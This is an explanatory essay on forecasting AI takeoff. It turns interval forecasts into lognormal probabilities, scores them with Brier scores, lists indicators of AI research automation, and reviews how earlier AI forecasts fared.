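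The events are harder to recognise than to name. Lifland and colleagues measure from roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so nobody can observe which it would make, and people might still be adding a lot to the AI's work at that point.

An experiment would be easier to judge. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI-only, human-only and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Timing could start when outside judges, who don't know which team did what, find that AI-only teams do at least as well as mixed ones on 20 projects lasting a month each. Identifying superintelligence would require similar tests in many unrelated fields.

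The judges also need a deadline. METR's judgement on whether Anthropic had reached its early warning threshold by 15 July, for example, came out on 5 November. That delay of almost four months would hardly matter in a forecast about decades, but it is most of a six-month interval. In their September paper with Hinton and Bengio, Chan and colleagues concede that an intelligence explosion is tricky to define precisely, and they leave the definition to future work.

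A forecast's conditions also need numbers. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in their November forecast. A testable version of that condition might be that no law or company policy cuts the leading developer's research computing by more than a quarter for over three months. If such a cut happened, the forecast would be void. The forecaster should also say how likely that is, because otherwise readers can't turn the forecast into a prediction about the actual world.

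The forecast needs a separate probability of no acceleration because a range of months leaves out that possibility. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, some takeoffs last only months, while others stall and need more computing power before they reach superintelligence. Early signs matter because the interval will happen only once, and by the time it ends, the forecast will have lost most of its use.

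### Turning 6 to 36 months into probabilities

Suppose "6 to 36 months" is an 80% interval, with a 10% chance of a shorter time and a 10% chance of a longer one. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a reasonable choice because times can't be negative and an event is more plausibly very late than equally early.

The median is then the square root of 6 × 36, or about 14.7 months. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is:

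(ln 36 − ln 6) / (2 × 1.28) = 0.70

Twelve months is 0.29 standard deviations below the median, which gives a 39% chance of superintelligence within a year of the first automated researcher.

If there is also a 40% chance that progress doesn't accelerate, and superintelligence would take more than three years in that case, every probability in the distribution has to be multiplied by 0.6.

| Time after the first automated AI researcher | Chance of superintelligence if progress accelerates | Chance with a 40% risk of no acceleration |
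|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10% | 6% |
| 12 months | 39% | 23% |
| 24 months | 76% | 46% |
| 36 months | 90% | 54% |

A headline that gives only "a median of 15 months" would hide this difference. The median across all cases is about 29 months, and if the chance of no acceleration were 50% or more, there would be no median within the period. The headline would also hide the width of the range. A forecaster with an 80% interval of 12 to 18 months has the same median of 14.7 months but gives only a 10% chance of superintelligence within a year.

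A complete forecast might read:

> If no law or company policy cuts the leading developer's research computing by more than a quarter for over three months, there is a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the first automated AI researcher. Acceleration means that software efficiency doubles at least twice as often as in the year before. If progress does accelerate, there is an 80% chance that superintelligence follows 6 to 36 months after the first automated researcher. An outside panel will date both events within 60 days, using tests it has published in advance.

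If the condition had a 75% chance of holding, the chance of superintelligence within a year and without a slowdown would be about 17%.

### Adding the start date

All these figures are measured from the arrival of the first automated AI researcher, which hasn't happened yet. Suppose it is equally likely to come in December 2027, December 2028 or December 2031, and that the interval after it doesn't depend on which date is right.

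| Superintelligence by December | Start known to be December 2028 | Start uncertain | Start uncertain, with a 40% risk of no acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| 2029 | 39% | 38% | 23% |
| 2030 | 76% | 55% | 33% |
| 2031 | 90% | 62% | 37% |
| 2033 | 98% | 91% | 54% |

If the start date is known, the 80% interval runs from June 2029 to December 2031. An uncertain start date doubles its width, to about October 2028 through November 2033, before counting the risk that no acceleration happens. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about how long after the start the event will come and still know very little about the year.

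The start date and the length of the interval may also be related. If early automation leaves more improvements for AI to find, as Forethought argues, an early start should make a short interval more likely. A forecaster who believes this should forecast the interval separately for each start date.

### Keeping score as the months pass

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If superintelligence doesn't arrive within a year of automation, a forecaster who gave it 39% scores 0.15 and one who gave it 23% scores 0.05. If it does arrive, they score 0.37 and 0.59.

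One such result is weak evidence of who had the better model. Even if 39% was exactly right, the event would not happen about three times in five. This is another reason to score forecasts of the early signs, which provide many results instead of one.

The forecast should also change with each year that passes after automation without superintelligence, because that is evidence about whether progress will accelerate. The chance that it won't accelerate rises from 40% at automation to 52% after one such year, 73% after two and 87% after three. The chance of superintelligence in the coming year starts at 23%, rises to 29% after the first year, and falls to 16% after the second. In practice, direct measurements of the pace of progress should change the estimate much sooner.

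### What each position predicts by the end of 2028

Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators of how far AI research is automated and what effects this has. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from surveys of staff, three from records of daily work, and four from information about companies' staff, computing power, spending and permissions for AI. Chan and colleagues recommend combining the indicators because each has weaknesses. For example, AI companies' benchmarks can leak into training data, and they mostly test software engineering rather than the ability to choose research ideas.

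The following table applies these indicators to the three positions. The index rows reuse three of the earlier projections for Anthropic's models, now counted from December 2026. In the rapid case the pace doubles with every 29 points gained, in the smooth case it stays at 29 points a year, and in the weak-feedback case it returns to 15 points a year. Each gain of about 9.7 points doubles the time horizon, which at 29 points a year matches the recent doubling time of four months.

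| Indicator and date | Rapid | Smooth exponential | Weak feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index points gained by June 2027 | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| By December 2027 | 49 | 29 | 15 |
| By December 2028 | Off the scale | 58 | 30 |
| Time horizon in June 2027, relative to December 2026 | 3.6 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| In December 2027 | 35 times | 8 times | 2.9 times |
| In December 2028 | Off the scale | 64 times | 8.6 times |
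| Share of research led by AI in June 2027 | Above 50% | About 43% | About 37% |
| In December 2027 | Near 100% | About 54% | About 44% |
| In December 2028 | Near 100% | About 74% | About 59% |
| Returns to research (r) at all three dates | Above 1 | About 1 | 1 or below |

The rapid figures for AI's share of research follow Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data. The smooth and weak figures start from the 26% that Anthropic reported for August and use the S-shaped curve in Kwa's model for METR. Kwa assumed that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, and that going from automating half of research tasks to 73% of them requires between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The smooth column uses the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale, and the weak column uses the slow end. These choices are illustrative, and supporters of each position could reasonably choose others,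 provided they did so before the results came in.

The index should distinguish the rapid and smooth views after about a year, but the time horizon may stop being useful around the same time. A 64-fold increase from METR's May estimate of 12 hours would mean tasks of about 770 hours, or 19 working weeks, and somebody would have to measure how long such tasks take people. Kinniment and colleagues already say AI abilities are getting harder to measure. The link to automation is also uncertain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it's unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and Kwa found that changing one assumption about the trend in the AI Futures Model could move that milestone from 2028 to 2049.

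Slower growth in the time horizon wouldn't necessarily mean that feedback was weak, either. *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning will by then use a sizable share of computing power, leaving less room to scale up reinforcement learning quickly.

Returns to research are the hardest to measure over short periods. Suppose software efficiency and cumulative research effort both double every six months, so that r is 1, and a company can measure the efficiency gain to within a factor of 1.5. After six months, its estimate of r could be from 0.4 to 1.6. After a year the range would be 0.7 to 1.3, and after two years 0.85 to 1.15. A forecast about r for June 2027 would therefore be almost impossible to score. Even a good estimate might not distinguish the smooth view from the weak one, because Naam puts r at about 1 and locates the weakness elsewhere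 in the loop.

Other indicators can help explain changes in pace. If AI takes over research, Chan and colleagues expect companies to shift computing power towards running AI internally, spend a larger share of their research budgets on it, and perhaps employ fewer researchers. If all these signs appeared while the index slowed to 15 points a year, automation would have happened, but the sceptics would still be right about the feedback.

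Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of these indicators, including productivity and how often people have to intervene in agents' work. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company has proposed thresholds at which the figures would trigger limits. Forecasters will have to set their own thresholds, and may need an auditor to resolve questions that depend on private data. Access to that data won't settle every dispute. METR says much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

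### How earlier forecasts have done

The best-documented mistake is underestimating progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

Forecasters did badly on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares language models' scores on three benchmarks with the probabilities people had given those results. Experts had given them 21%, 25% and 44%, and superforecasters 9%, 7% and 20%. The experts' average Brier score on these questions is about 0.50 and the superforecasters' is 0.77, so both groups would have done better by answering 50% each time. Three related benchmarks are a small sample, but both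 groups underestimated progress on all of them.

Later panels also underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Todd reports that the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd, who was on the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, almost 28 years too late.

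Todd thinks he erred partly because he misread the curve. On a logarithmic scale, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He also expected the faster trend after 2024 to slow partway back to the old one. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

His account also shows why a forecast has to specify its measure. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and Todd says this happened in April. But METR's May report put the best public models at about an hour and a half. The answer to a question about "the time horizon" could depend on which models and which version of the test the question covers.

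Public claims by prominent people have often been too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September. Only one had come true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Hinton's prediction that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most publicized predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't describe AI forecasting as a whole.

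Some forecasts in *AI 2027* were too high and others too low. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% on a standard coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The overall estimate also depends on the averaging method, since the February data gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84% if the predictions aren't grouped into categories first.

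At 65% of the pace that *AI 2027* predicted, the takeoff it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to November 2028. Models were scoring lower than the scenario predicted but apparently speeding up research more. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment that AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

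Some of the delay relative to *AI 2027* was to be expected. Todd notes that the scenario described its authors' most likely outcome, not their median. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the most likely time comes before the median. In the 6 to 36 month example, the most likely time is about 9 months and the median is 14.7. If events matched that median exactly, they would seem to be moving at 61% of the pace of a scenario built on the most likely time.

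METR's result also surprised people who follow the evidence closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Their surprise surprised Mowshowitz, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 starts where Greenblatt's ends, but Greenblatt's range had no probability attached, so nobody can say how large the error was. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are easier to score because they came with probabilities.

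This record is a reason to put more probability on fast progress in well-specified tasks, and to widen ranges in both directions for everything else. It provides very little evidence about the takeoff interval, because no forecast of that interval can be scored yet. In 2025, Kokotajlo himself trusted the AI Futures Project's model less for the speed of takeoff than for the date of automation. Repeating the same questions would at least show how opinions change as evidence arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's new answers to a question from its first wave in 2025.

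### Beyond superintelligence

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge argued that forecasting fails once machines are more intelligent than people. He expected such machines within 30 years, and wrote that he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge, who was also a novelist, had noticed that science fiction writers struggled to describe believable futures beyond that point.

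He argues that greater intelligence would then be driving events. If we could predict a superintelligence's plans in detail, we could think of them ourselves, and it wouldn't be much more intelligent than we are. A beginner playing against the best chess program can't predict its next move, but can predict with near certainty that it will win. We can sometimes predict an outcome without being able to predict the steps to it, provided we know the player's goal, but we might not know a superintelligence's goal.

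Some limits would remain. A signal can't travel halfway round the Earth in less than about 67 milliseconds, and a chip can't do more calculations than its circuits allow. Construction times are a slightly weaker limit. Most chips running six months after superintelligence would be ones people had made or ordered before it arrived, so a forecaster could estimate their number from factory output and data centres under construction. Budgets are weaker still, because a company with a superintelligence could probably raise far more money than its past revenue would suggest.

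These limits are much less useful for predicting what a superintelligence would do within them. It might find an algorithm that makes the same chips a thousand times as useful, or a strategy that makes the number of chips unimportant. Forecasters can still give probabilities for broad outcomes, such as whether electricity generation will double within three years, but they have little basis for listing the inventions that would cause the doubling.

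People's responses may be unpredictable well before that. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote years before *AI 2027*. The scenario's technical forecasts mostly held up, including the progression from chatbots to models that write notes to themselves and then to agents, but its predictions about politics and culture mostly didn't. Nardo argues that politics and culture, which are less predictable, increasingly determine how AI develops, and that methods that work for technical trends can give the wrong answer about politics. If so, a forecaster should be less confident about whether a government will slow research in 2028 than about how fast research would go if it didn't.
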